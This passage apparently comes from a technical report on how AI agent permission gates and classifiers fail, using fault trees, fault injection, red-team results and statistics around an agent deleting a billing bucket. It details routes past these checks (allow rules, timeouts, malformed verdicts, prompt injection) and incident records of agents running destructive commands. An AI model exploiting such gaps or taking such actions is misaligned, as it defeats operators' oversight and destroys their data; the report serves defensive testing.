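The analyst lists each way of failing separately because the effects can be very different. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely et al., 1981) gives the example of two amplifiers, either of which can do the job alone. If one goes dead, the other keeps working, but a short circuit in either one brings down the system. Each amplifier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and 90% of failures are the harmless kind. Treating every failure as serious puts the chance of losing the system at about 2 in 1,000,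 while counting only the serious kinds puts it at 2 in 10,000.

A gate's classifier can also fail in more than one way. If it doesn't respond, a fail-closed setting stops the bucket deletion, but if it wrongly returns "allow", the deletion runs. A single row labelled "classifier fails" would hide this difference. The table below applies FMEA to the deletion, with at least one row for each of the five steps that must go right.

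| Step | Way it fails | Effect on the deletion | How to detect it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the gate | A user's allow rule matches the delete command | Runs unchecked | The deletion has no verdict on record | Narrow the rule, or suspend allow rules for shell commands |
| Assembling the input | Compaction removes "don't touch anything to do with billing" | May run | Test with a long conversation, since the logs look normal | Put the limit in the standing instructions |
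| Assembling the input | The conversation is too long for the gate | Stops, runs or goes to the user, depending on the product | Missing verdicts continue for the rest of the session | Shorten the conversation |
| Judging the action | The gate treats a vague request as consent | Runs | Review allowed deletions, since the logs look normal | Improve the rules; remove the agent's permission to delete buckets |
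| Returning the verdict | The reply arrives too late | Depends on the failure setting | Count timeouts separately from approvals | Fail closed for deletions |
| Returning the verdict | The reply is unreadable | Runs if the software looks only for the word "block" | Send malformed replies in a test | Accept only an explicit "allow" |
| Enforcing the verdict | A hook signals a refusal with the wrong exit code | Runs unless another check stops it | Send an action that the hook should block | Correct the code; make hook failures block |
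| Enforcing the verdict | A hook changes the bucket's name after approval | Deletes a different bucket | Compare the approved command with the one that ran | Check the action again after any change |

The *Fault Tree Handbook* warns that the exercise is futile if it becomes form-filling, and that nobody should analyse a complex system alone. One of its authors had worked as a draughtsman on minesweepers, where separate teams drew the hull, the wiring and the plumbing. The combined plans for one room showed a drain that kept the door from opening properly. The wrong exit code is the same kind of fault, because the script and the software that runs it each work as their developers intended. The people who maintain the agent, the gate and the storage should therefore go through the table together.

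FMEA's main weakness is that it considers one failure at a time. Suppose the company adds a hook to block the deletion of billing buckets, but someone mistypes its path and it never starts. In the table, that looks tolerable because the classifier still checks the command. An allow rule that lets the command skip the classifier also looks tolerable, because the hook still blocks the deletion. But if both faults are present, neither the hook nor the classifier checks the command, and the deletion runs.

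Checking every combination soon becomes impractical as rows are added. Eight rows make 28 pairs, and 40 make 780. According to the handbook, a matrix can be used to work through every pair, but this is feasible only for fairly simple systems.

### Working backwards from the harmful action

A fault tree starts with the event that the operator wants to prevent and asks what could have caused it, then asks the same about each cause. Some causes are enough by themselves, while others lead to the event only in combination. Engineers call the junctions in the tree "gates", but it is less confusing to label them "all" and "any" when the system under study is itself a gate. This simplified tree covers a setup with both the classifier and the billing hook:

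```
The agent deletes the invoice bucket without permission
└─ ALL of these happen:
   ├─ The agent proposes the deletion
   ├─ The agent's credentials permit it
   ├─ The classifier doesn't stop it, for ANY of these reasons:
   │  ├─ An allow rule lets the command skip the classifier
   │  ├─ The classifier wrongly returns "allow"
   │  └─ No verdict arrives AND the software runs the action
   └─ The hook doesn't stop it, for ANY of these reasons:
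      ├─ The hook's path is wrong, so it never starts
      └─ The hook signals a refusal with the wrong exit code
```

The next step is to find the minimal cut sets, which NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) defines as the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the event at the top. This tree has six, because any of the three classifier faults can combine with either of the two hook faults. One of them is the pair that FMEA missed. All six also need credentials that permit the deletion, so removing that permission closes every path, while fixing the allow rule would close only two.

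A cut set with a single event deserves attention first, because one fault is enough to cause the harm. The events in a larger cut set can be more likely to occur together than they seem if they share a cause. NASA gives the example of identical valves that all fail from the same manufacturing defect. In the bucket's tree, the allow rule and the hook's path may be in the same settings file, so one careless edit could introduce both faults.

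A fault tree covers only the causes of the event at its top. A tree for wrongful deletions would not include the earlier case in which a gate blocks the cancellation of a stolen password. That case needs its own tree, but an operator may not need many. According to the *Fault Tree Handbook*, analysts of the Minuteman missile drew only three, and these took them through the whole system.

The tree also includes only the causes that its analysts considered realistic. The handbook describes a system with two redundant parts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, so the calculated chance that both fail is 1 in a million. If the analysts left out an outside event with a chance of 1 in 10,000, the system is about 100 times more likely to fail than they calculated. An operator can find some of the missing causes by testing and others only from incidents.

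### Breaking the gate on purpose

According to its documentation, Claude Code denies an action when no verdict arrives, so the branch of the tree where an action proceeds without a verdict should be impossible there. Fault injection tests such claims by deliberately causing the fault. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system.

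A small program between the agent's software and the gate can produce most of the faults. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes one called MCP-Injector, which sits between an agent and its external tools. It can alter a reply, delay it or leave the caller waiting indefinitely, and it follows a repeatable schedule and logs what it did to each call. It can also pass everything through unchanged, so testers can check that the program itself isn't causing the failures. An operator could build a similar program for a gate, and should use it on a copy of the system with disposable storage.

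| Fault | How to create it | What to look for besides whether the action ran |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier stopped | Refuse its connections | Do retries end, or does the agent wait forever? |
| Slow reply | Hold the reply until just after the time limit | Does a late "allow" release the action, or a different one? |
| No reply | Accept the request and send nothing back | Does the software have a time limit at all? |
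| Malformed reply | Send an empty reply, half a reply and one with a renamed field | Does any version count as "allow"? |
| Overfilled context | Pad the conversation with harmless text | Do interactive and unattended sessions differ? |
| Rate limit | Return a "too many requests" error | Does it trigger the same setting as an outage? |

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) tests agents whose tools fail. The failures it tests include close equivalents of the malformed replies and the rate limit, as well as dropped connections and out-of-date data.

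Each fault needs two test actions: one that the gate normally allows, such as deleting a scratch bucket the user has named, and one that it normally blocks. If neither action runs during the fault, the gate failed closed. If both run, it failed open. If only the normally allowed action runs, the fault probably never reached the gate, and the tester has to repeat the test. A tester who sent only the normally blocked action and saw it stop wouldn't know whether the failure setting or an ordinary "block" decision had stopped it.

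The tester should check whether the deletion ran by looking for the bucket itself, because the log may also be wrong. The log entry should show that no verdict arrived. If it shows "allow" or "block", the operator has also found a fault in the records.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *When Agentic Executions Fail* why testers also need to confirm that each fault took effect. They injected ten kinds of fault into five agent applications and compared each faulty run with a normal run on the same input. When they added about 15 seconds to messages between agents, runs ranged from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower than normal, because the agents' other work varied so much in length. A tester who looked only at the total time could have concluded that the software handled a delay well when the delay was barely noticeable.

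*Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) uses experiments on cloud software to distinguish a component that stops from one that keeps running badly. Stopping a component tests only the first case. An operator can test the second by replacing the classifier with a stand-in that always returns "allow". The deletion will run, because the software has received a valid verdict. The operator can then check whether anyone notices, and whether a backup or limited credentials would have saved the invoices.

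People are unlikely to notice a gate failure from the logs alone. Zhang and colleagues injected ten kinds of fault, one of which overrode a guardrail's verdict so that the log recorded a "pass" for a request the guardrail should have blocked. They then gave the logs to several language models and asked what had gone wrong. Across all ten kinds, the best model identified the fault in 24.8% of cases. The overridden verdict was almost undetectable, even when the models could compare the log with one from a normal run.

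### Sending a known-bad action through the live gate

A more reliable way to catch this fault is to send an action whose correct verdict is already known. Palo Alto Networks' SaaS Agent Security service can act as an external checker for Copilot Studio, and its guide, *Configure SaaS Agent Security as an External Threat Detection System*, includes a short test prompt that always produces a "Block" decision. An operator who enters this prompt in any deployed agent should see an error message that it was blocked. The verdict should arrive within a second, because after that Copilot Studio may proceed without it.

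The test covers more than the connection check that Microsoft's admin centre runs during setup, which confirms only that the service is reachable and working. The error message appears only if the test prompt passes through the agent, gets a verdict in time and is blocked. If no message appears, something on the route is broken, but the test doesn't show which part.

The prompt gets a "Block" every time, so it doesn't test detection or show how the service would judge "clear out the storage we're not using". It is also a user message, so operators who rely on the service to check tool calls need a separate test for those.

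Operators of other gates can make their own test action. In auto mode, for example, an operator could create an empty bucket, add a `hard_deny` rule against deleting it while keeping the default rules, and ask the agent to delete it. If the gate allows the deletion, no data is lost. The rule shouldn't go in `permissions.deny`, because Claude Code would then block the command before it reached the classifier. The agent may also refuse to propose the deletion, so the operator has to check that the gate received the command before counting the test as passed.

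A successful test covers only the path it ran through the system. In the forum thread *Hooks afterAgentResponse / afterAgentThought not firing in headless CLI*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported that two hooks didn't run in unattended sessions. Those hooks only record what the agent writes, but a blocking hook could have the same fault. Operators should therefore repeat the test in each mode and environment they use.

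### Matching every action to a verdict

An operator can find routes that nobody thought to test by listing everything the agent did and looking for the gate's verdict on each action. An action with no verdict went through a coverage gap, or ran after a fault on a gate that fails open. An action that ran despite a "block" verdict points to an enforcement gap. The operator should also compare the command that ran with the text the gate approved, in case a hook changed it after approval.

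Claude Code can export much of what this needs. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, lists separate events for the decision on a tool call and for its result. Anthropic also offers detailed traces, still in beta, that record the wait for a permission decision separately from the execution. By default, neither includes the text of commands, so an operator would see that a shell command ran but not that it deleted a bucket. Setting `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` to `1` adds this text, but commands can contain passwords, so the operator then has to restrict access to the logs.

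The result event can include a `decision_source` field, which records who or what allowed the action. Anthropic's listed values for this field cover settings, hooks and several kinds of user response, but none is specific to the classifier. Before relying on the field, an operator should run one action that the classifier approves and one that an allow rule exempts, and check that the two records differ.

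Most unmatched actions will be harmless. In the snapshot of Codex use described earlier, 9,280 of 10,000 actions never went to the reviewer, by design. It makes sense to start with the few kinds of action that can do serious damage, such as deletions and outgoing messages, and to get the list of those actions from the system that carried them out. The storage provider's log would include a deletion made by a script the agent started, whereas the agent's log might show only that it ran the script.

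A missing record may also result from a logging fault. In *`tool_call:completed` event lost after connection reconnect in `stream-json` mode*, another Cursor user described a tool call whose start appeared in the output but whose completion was lost when the connection dropped. While waiting for the missing event, the user's software grouped 11 tool calls into a step that should have had about two. Before treating an unmatched deletion as a coverage gap, an operator should check whether other records disappeared at the same time.

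### Asking outsiders to find wrong verdicts

Log matching doesn't catch cases where the gate examines the deletion and wrongly allows it, because the verdict is on record. To find those errors, people have to try to cause them. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks doing this with auto mode. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and looked for ones that the classifier would allow. Apollo also used existing benchmarks and a more dynamic form of attack testing, according to its *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026).

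Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and recommendations. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo retested it on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. This held-out set matters because a developer can block the attacks it has been shown without making the gate better at stopping new ones.

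Anthropic reports that the new classifier caught about half the held-out attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of that drop comes from attacks Anthropic had seen, so the held-out result is better evidence of a general improvement. Neither company gives the number of attacks or says whether false alarms increased. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were deliberately difficult and that 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use.

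The newly missed attacks are easy to overlook in an average. Suppose the old classifier missed 12 attacks in 100. If the new one catches half of those but misses 2% of the other 88, it misses about 8 in total, including almost 2 that the old one stopped. An operator who changes a gate's rules should therefore rerun the tests the gate used to pass as well as the ones it failed.

The exercise also led Apollo Research to ask whether a gate should step in when an agent introduces a risky change or when the change takes effect. More testing can't answer that question. If the agent writes a script that deletes the invoice bucket, blocking the script early may interrupt harmless work, but waiting until it runs leaves only one chance to stop it. Testers need to know when the developer meant the gate to act before they can call an allowed script a miss.

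### What incident records add

Incidents reveal causes that nobody put in the table or the tree. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) records 118 failures by coding agents working on a private repository of the author's job applications, language study and personal deadlines. Most of the failures come from six weeks of daily use. The author also designed the system, wrote most of the fixes and settled disagreements about how to classify the failures. Mistakes corrected in conversation usually left no record, and 35 of the 48 entries in the largest category, out-of-date documentation, came from a single day of audits. The ledger is therefore useful for its examples but can't show how often such failures happen elsewhere.

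Six of the 118 failures were destructive or risky actions. To stop such actions, the system used a small gate, a script that compared each shell command with a list of forbidden patterns. In 74 recorded sessions, it blocked all four attempts to overwrite a shared repository's history and 13 of 19 commands to delete whole folders. The study extracted only counts from the sessions, so it doesn't show whether the six folder deletions that the gate didn't block were harmful.

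The script's pattern for one destructive command still didn't match when an option came before the subcommand. Claude Code's rule for `git push` has the same weakness. The script also blocked an edit to a document that merely quoted a forbidden command, and the same false alarm came back weeks later.

Some fixes caused new failures. To keep agents from editing out-of-date files, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a timer that regularly fetched the latest versions. While agents were working, the timer set aside and reapplied their unsaved changes 197 times, sometimes causing conflicts between versions of a file, until a further fix paused it during agent sessions. In another case, an agent removed a personal identifier from a file, then wrote the identifier into the log entry about the removal, which the system's secret scanner didn't check. An analyst listing the ways each component could fail might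 well have missed both failures, because they were caused by the repairs.

Fixes often didn't last, either. The same kind of failure recurred after 39 of the 118 fixes and did not recur for at least a week after 8. For the other 71, the records were too recent or too sparse to tell. A new fix therefore needs its own row in the FMEA table, and the incident that prompted it can become a repeatable test.

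Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tried this with five old failures, running each task three times in a copy of the repository from just before the fix and three times with only the fix added. The 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. In one of the original failures, an agent had wiped out unsaved notes with a destructive command, and the fix was the pattern-matching script. The agent in the six new runs used a different model and never tried the command, so the script had nothing to block. To learn whether a gate still stops an old mistake, an operator has to send it the original command directly, because the current agent may never propose it.

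## How likely is a harmful action to get through overall?

The miss rate covers only the harmful actions on which the gate gives a verdict. Before giving an agent credentials that can delete storage buckets, an operator needs to know what fraction of all the harmful actions the agent proposes would take effect. That fraction, the pass probability, depends on five rates.

### Combining the rates

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented example |
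|---|---|---:|
| *u* | Share of harmful actions never sent to the gate | 5% |
| *n* | Share of those sent that get no verdict | 1% |
| *a* | Share of actions without a verdict that run anyway | 100% if the gate fails open, 0% if it fails closed |
| *m* | Miss rate among actions that get a verdict | 10% |
| *e* | Share of blocks that the software doesn't enforce | 2% |

Suppose agents propose 100,000 harmful actions and the gate fails open. The 5,000 that skip the gate run. Of the other 95,000, 950 get no verdict and run too. The gate wrongly allows 9,405 of the remaining 94,050. It blocks 84,645, but the software fails to enforce 1,693 of those blocks. In total 17,048 harmful actions run, or 17.0%. As a formula, the pass probability *P* is:

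*P* = *u* + (1 − *u*)[*n* × *a* + (1 − *n*)(*m* + (1 − *m*)*e*)]

If the gate fails closed, the 950 actions without a verdict stop and *P* falls to 16.1%.

Each rate in the formula has to come from the harmful actions that reached that step, but the steps don't have to be independent. In the test by Ji and colleagues, 35.9% of unsafe actions skipped auto mode's classifier, which missed 70.3% of the rest. With *n* and *e* set to zero, the formula gives their overall rate of 81.0%. An operator who took *u* from ordinary logs could be badly wrong. In the snapshot of Codex use described earlier, 92.8% of all actions never went to the reviewer, but the share for harmful actions may differ.

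The next table starts from the gate that fails open and makes one change at a time.

| Change | *P* normally (*n* = 1%) | *P* in an outage (*n* = 50%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 17.0% | 58.1% |
| Halve the coverage gaps | 14.9% | 57.0% |
| Halve the miss rate | 12.4% | 55.8% |
| Halve the unenforced blocks | 16.2% | 57.7% |
| Halve the missing verdicts | 16.6% | 37.2% |
| Fail closed | 16.1% | 10.6% |

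On a normal day, the operator gains most by reducing misses and then by closing coverage gaps. Closing a gap may be easier, since it can take as little as deleting an allow rule. Even if the gate never missed, the other faults would keep *P* at 7.8%. During the outage, the failure setting matters far more than anything else in the table.

When the gate fails closed, *P* is lower during the outage than on a normal day, because the software stops some actions that a working gate would have wrongly allowed. It also stops harmless work. A low *P* can therefore come from a broken gate. *Same Operation, Different Permission* reports a run in which a guardrail let through none of 80 forbidden requests but correctly denied only 22. The software blocked the other 58 because the guardrail's replies were unusable, and only 10 of 80 permitted requests went ahead. When the researchers forced the replies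 into the right format, the guardrail still let through no forbidden requests, and 71 permitted ones went ahead. If the original version had failed open, those 58 forbidden requests, 72.5% of the total, would have run.

### When faults and harmful actions coincide

A gate that works 99% of the time has an *n* of 1% only if harmful actions are no more common during its faults than at other times. If 10% of harmful actions arrive during the 1% of the time when the gate is down, *n* is 10%. If the gate fails open, *P* then rises from 17.0% to 24.6%, although its reported uptime is still 99%.

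A harmful action and a gate failure can coincide even without an attacker. Busy periods bring both more proposed actions and more rate-limit refusals, and an agent is most likely to have lost an early instruction in conversations that are too long for the gate.

Xu (2026), in *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, measured this kind of link in a system that generates interactive products from written requests. Some of its automated checks load the finished product in a browser. Over four runs, the system skipped those checks on 144 of 895 broken builds but only 1 of 972 acceptable ones, always because it had classified the build as unsafe to load. It recorded each skip as a pass. With those skips, even perfect checks could have caught at most about 84% of the broken builds.

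These checks examine finished products rather than proposed actions, but an average would be misleading in the same way. If 1 build in 10 were broken, the system would skip the checks on about 1.7% of all builds but 16.1% of the broken ones. Xu's data come from one deployment, and the four runs may include some of the same builds.

Most operators see too few harmful actions to measure *n* for them directly. They can estimate it better by calculating the no-verdict rate separately for deletions and other dangerous kinds of action, and for the busiest hours.

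### How far to trust a measured rate

Anthropic's 17% miss rate corresponds to about 9 misses in 52 cases. A Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true rate when there are so few cases. According to *Cortex* (2026), its two ends are the values of *p* that solve:

(*p̂* − *p*)² = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *N*

Here *p̂* is the measured rate, *N* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 9 misses in 52, the interval is roughly 9% to 30%. If the other rates in the example stay the same and the gate fails closed, *P* could be from about 15% to 34%. That range is far larger than the one-point difference between failing open and failing closed on a normal day.

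The count of 9 is inferred. Nine misses in 52 would be 17.3%, which fits, but the 6.6% that Anthropic reports for the first stage alone doesn't match any whole number of cases, since three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. The percentages may be averages over several runs, but repeating the same 52 cases wouldn't add new situations to the sample.

The interval also accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled. Ji and colleagues give a 95% interval of 73.8% to 87.4% for their 81% figure, which doesn't overlap with the interval for Anthropic's 17%. Both figures can be correct because the cases differ so much. An operator whose users write vague requests about shared infrastructure should give more weight to the higher figure.

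Testing the whole system avoids having to combine uncertain rates. Wu and colleagues gave an agent 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark and measured the share that ended in harm. It was 6.7% with their gate, Caper, and 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. This share isn't the same as *P*, because a task can also end safely when the agent never proposes anything harmful. It also doesn't identify which step failed.

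Anthropic commissioned another test of this kind from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text in something the agent reads, such as a web page, to redirect the agent. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each on the versions of Claude Code and Codex that were public on 17 July 2026. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios. The attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't among the models in the results. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as stolen data or financial fraud.

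| Model and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Latest Claude models in `bypassPermissions` mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Full Access mode | 19.03% |

The zero success rate is weak evidence of how well auto mode's classifier works. Fewer than 1 attack in 1,000 succeeded against the Claude models even with the permission checks bypassed, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch. Anthropic says the results measure the underlying model, because the test used a simple browser tool without the safeguards built into the companies' own browser tools. It also says OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the Codex result.

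A result of zero successes also needs an upper limit. The earlier approximation, 3 ÷ *N*, is known as the rule of three. It works here because the chance of no successes in *N* independent attempts, (1 − *p*)ᴺ, is about 5% when *p* is 3 ÷ *N*. For 720 attempts, the upper limit is about 0.4%.

Ten runs of one scenario count as fewer than ten independent attempts, because a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes the standard correction, which divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*. *k* is the number of runs per scenario, and *ρ* measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

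| *ρ* | Effective number of attempts | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.2% |

When every result is zero, *ρ* can't be estimated from the data, so the cautious choice is to treat the 72 scenarios as the independent units and use the limit of about 4%.

Other tests suggest *ρ* is well above zero. VentureBeat reports that one attack on Claude Opus 4.6, which was using a graphical interface without safeguards, succeeded in 17.8% of single attempts and in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have passed 95% by the 16th.

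A single-attempt rate can still greatly understate the risk from a persistent attacker. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes attack success rates against Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. Operators therefore need to know how many attempts a published rate allows.

A statistical limit applies only to attacks like the ones tested. Less than three weeks after Anthropic published its result of zero, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described an attack on auto mode found by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who claims it works 80% of the time.

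### Faults that nobody notices

Some faults produce no error, so they last until somebody tests the gate. One check that Xu studied was meant to detect blank output, but it flagged none of the 90 builds that people had labelled blank. The records showed only that those builds had passed. By the rule of three, the check catches at most about 3.3% of blank builds.

If silent faults occur at a steady rate *λ* and the operator tests the gate every *T* days, a fault lasts half an interval on average before a test reveals it. The gate is therefore down without anyone knowing for about this share of the time:

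*λT* ÷ 2

With one silent fault every 180 days, the share is 1.9% with weekly tests and 0.3% with daily tests. If the fault makes the gate return "allow" for everything, *P* in the earlier fail-closed example rises from 16.1% to 17.7% with weekly tests and to 16.3% with daily tests. On a normal day, switching from weekly to daily tests would reduce *P* by more than changing the gate from failing open to failing closed.

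The formula comes from engineering for equipment such as emergency shut-off valves. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, by Britain's workplace-safety regulator, HSE, takes it from part 6 of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems. Several of the formula's assumptions may not hold for an AI gate.

The formula works only when its result is small. For a gate tested every 180 days, it gives 50%, while the exact answer for a constant fault rate is about 37%.

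Repairs must also be quick compared with the time between tests. If each repair takes two days, repairs add about 1.1% downtime (2 ÷ 180), nearly four times the hidden downtime with daily tests. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, count this known downtime only if the equipment keeps operating during the repair. An operator can avoid it by holding the actions that need the gate until the gate is fixed.

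The test also has to reveal every fault. HSE describes a valve that is fully tested every four years. Adding a partial test every three months cuts its average chance of failing when needed from 3.2% to 1.5%, but even constant partial tests couldn't bring it below 1.4%, because some faults appear only in the full test. The known-bad test action described earlier is also partial, since it follows only one route through the system. If a daily test action reveals half of a gate's silent faults and a monthly review finds the rest, the gate is down unnoticed for about 4.3% of the time, compared with 0.3% if the daily test revealed them all.

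Finally, tests should be much more frequent than the events the equipment guards against. HSE's rule of thumb is that the rate of those events multiplied by *T* should be far below 1. For a gate, those events are harmful actions, not all the actions it checks. With one harmful action a month, the product is about 0.23 for weekly tests and 0.03 for daily ones. NTNU and SINTEF, a Norwegian university and research institute, note that the 1998 edition of IEC 61508 classed a safety function as high-demand once the event rate exceeded 2 ÷ *T*, or two a week with weekly tests. If an agent proposed two harmful actions a day, a silent fault would let about seven run, on average, before a weekly test revealed it. The gate would still be down only 1.9% of the time, but nearly every silent fault would lead to harm.

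A second gate helps less if both can fail for the same reason. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives a formula for two redundant parts that accounts for failures with a shared cause. By that formula, two gates that each fail silently once every 180 days and are tested weekly would both be down about 0.05% of the time if their faults are unrelated. If 1 fault in 10 disables both, for example because they use the same settings file, the figure rises to about 0.24%, mostly because of the shared faults.

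## What should operators be told about each failure path?

An operator on duty who finds "Not run" in a transcript has to work out whether the invoices are in danger. To do that, they need the failure-path list, with an entry for the condition that just occurred. A pass probability is no use for this, though it can help a company decide whether to let an agent delete storage buckets at all.

### What goes into an entry

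An entry starts with the condition, described precisely enough for an operator to recognise it, such as "the gate doesn't reply before the time limit" rather than "the gate malfunctions". It then gives the result, which is allow, block or refer to a person. If the result depends on a setting, or on whether anyone is at the keyboard, the entry should give it for each case.

The entry then describes what the operator sees and quotes any message exactly so that people can search for it. It also estimates how long the condition can last unnoticed. For a silent fault, that depends on how often the operator tests the gate or compares its records with what the agent did. The estimate affects how long to keep backups, because a backup that expires after 30 days can't restore the data if somebody discovers a deletion after 60.

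Operators also need the name and default value of the setting that changes the result, since many will never have changed it. The entry should describe the risk that remains at the safest setting and give a countermeasure. It should also record the software version, the date and the evidence, including whether that evidence comes from the developer's documentation or from our own test.

A developer can write most of this documentation, but only the operator knows which allow rules its users have added or how often anyone reads the logs. The developer should leave those fields visibly blank for the operator to fill in.

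### Three entries for the bucket-deleting agent

Suppose the company runs Claude Code 2.1.314 in auto mode and wrote these entries in November 2026. The company, its routines and its tests are invented, but the product descriptions follow Anthropic's documentation.

| Field | Entry 1: the gate times out |
|---|---|
| Condition | The classifier doesn't return a verdict on the deletion before Claude Code stops waiting. |
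| Result | Block. |
| What the operator sees | Text reporting a problem with the classifier, or a dim row beginning "Not run". |
| Time unnoticed | None if the user is watching. In an unattended run, until somebody reads the transcript or misses the work. |
| Setting and default | No known setting makes auto mode run the action without a verdict. `API_TIMEOUT_MS` limits the wait for a request to ten minutes by default, but we haven't checked whether it covers the classifier. |
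| Remaining risk | A user tired of waiting switches to `bypassPermissions`, and the deletion runs unchecked. |
| Countermeasure | Block the storage tool's delete command with `permissions.deny` in managed settings, which also works in bypass mode. Tell users to switch to manual approval instead. |
| Evidence | Anthropic's documentation, May and October 2026. Our test on 3 November: 20 delayed replies, no deletions. |

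| Field | Entry 2: an allow rule skips the gate |
|---|---|
| Condition | A user has allowed every command that begins with the storage tool's name, including the one that deletes buckets. |
| Result | Allow. The classifier never receives the command. |
| What the operator sees | Nothing unusual. The deletion has no verdict on record. |
| Time unnoticed | Up to seven days after a deletion, because we compare the storage provider's log with the gate's verdicts weekly. The rule itself could go unnoticed for months. |
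| Setting and default | `autoMode.classifyAllShell`, off by default. |
| Remaining risk | With the setting on, the classifier may still wrongly allow the deletion. Allow rules for external tools still skip it. |
| Countermeasure | Turn the setting on and delete the rule. |
| Evidence | Anthropic's documentation, October 2026. Our test on 4 November: the agent deleted an empty bucket and no verdict appeared. |

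| Field | Entry 3: the gate mistakes a vague request for permission |
|---|---|
| Condition | A user writes something like "clear out the storage we're not using", and the classifier decides that this covers the invoice bucket. |
| Result | Allow. |
| What the operator sees | A deletion that looks properly approved, with no error. |
| Time unnoticed | Possibly until somebody needs an invoice. |
| Setting and default | No failure setting helps. A built-in `soft_deny` rule covers mass deletion of cloud storage, but the user's consent overrides it. The built-in `hard_deny` list has no rule about buckets. |
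| Remaining risk | Unknown for our users' requests. Published miss rates range from 17% on 52 real cases to 70.3% of examined actions on ambiguous requests. Both come from an older classifier. |
| Countermeasure | Give the agent credentials that can't delete billing buckets. Keep a tested backup for at least a year. |
| Evidence | Anthropic, March 2026; Ji and colleagues, April 2026. We haven't tested the installed version. |

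Entry 1 belongs on the list even though the gate fails closed, because people's reaction to the block can still lead to the deletion. Writing the entry also showed that the company should test how long a check can take. As of May 2026, Anthropic's default was up to ten retries after a failed request. If the ten-minute limit and all ten retries apply to the classifier, a single check could take nearly two hours.

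The most valuable countermeasures are those that don't depend on the classifier, because they work for more than one entry. Removing the agent's permission to delete billing buckets closes all three paths. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use auto mode but configure their settings to block the most dangerous commands outright, such as the recursive delete, which removes a folder and everything in it.

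### What "fails closed" leaves out

If the documentation for this gate had been only the words "fails closed", it would have filled just one of the 24 fields above, the result of the timeout. An operator couldn't have learned from it which message to search for, whether the rest of an unattended run continues, or whether a conversation too long for the gate counts as a failure or goes to the user. The operator might also have wrongly assumed that the phrase covered the allow rule and the vague request.

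AegisAgent's *Fail-closed behavior guide* is much more detailed. AegisAgent is a gateway that authorises agents' tool calls. Its guide describes 24 conditions, each with what the software denies, what it still allows and why. For example, if the security event queue is full, the gateway denies high-risk actions and any that change something, because it couldn't record them, but it still evaluates low-risk reads. Most entries also include the reason text or error code that an operator would see.

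The guide still has gaps. It concludes that every high-risk action is denied while a gateway dependency is down, but its row on an unreachable gateway covers only tool calls made through the `@protect_tool` wrapper. If a developer forgot to wrap the function that deletes buckets, the deletion would presumably bypass the gateway. The guide has no row for that, or for a policy that wrongly permits an action.

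The evidence is also weaker than it first appears, because AegisAgent claims a test for every row but names tests for only about ten of the 24. One of the tests listed for an unreachable gateway is `test_authorize_deny`. Judging by its name, it may check how the software handles an ordinary denial, which would prove little about an outage. Naming the tests is still good practice, because readers can look them up and see what they check.

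### Good practice in existing documentation

Claude Code's messages distinguish actions the classifier judged unsafe from actions for which it gave no usable answer. A real denial can also include the name of the rule behind it, such as "[Production Deploy]", and the user can print that rule's full wording. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the classifier keeps denying a command the user wants to run without review, Anthropic suggests adding an allow rule. Adding one after a timeout would permanently exempt the command from review because of a fault that lasted a few minutes.

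Cisco's page on DefenseClaw distinguishes three settings with similar names and lists which part of the software reads each one, so operators can confirm that the older `fail_mode` fields have no effect on the hooks. Cisco also quotes the message that appears when an operator has chosen to block actions during an outage, so that engineers can search for it. It advises operators who choose the strictest settings to have someone alerted as soon as the gateway goes down.

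Acteon is a gateway that can ask a language model to check an action before passing it on. According to Acteon's *LLM Guardrails*, the gateway separately counts the actions the model allowed, the actions it denied and the checks that ended in an error. A timeout therefore doesn't inflate the count of approvals or denials. But the error count rises whether the gateway then stops the action or runs it. An operator who finds 500 errors needs to know how `fail_open` was set at the time to tell whether 500 actions were stopped or up to 500 ran. Separate error counters for the two outcomes would remove this ambiguity.

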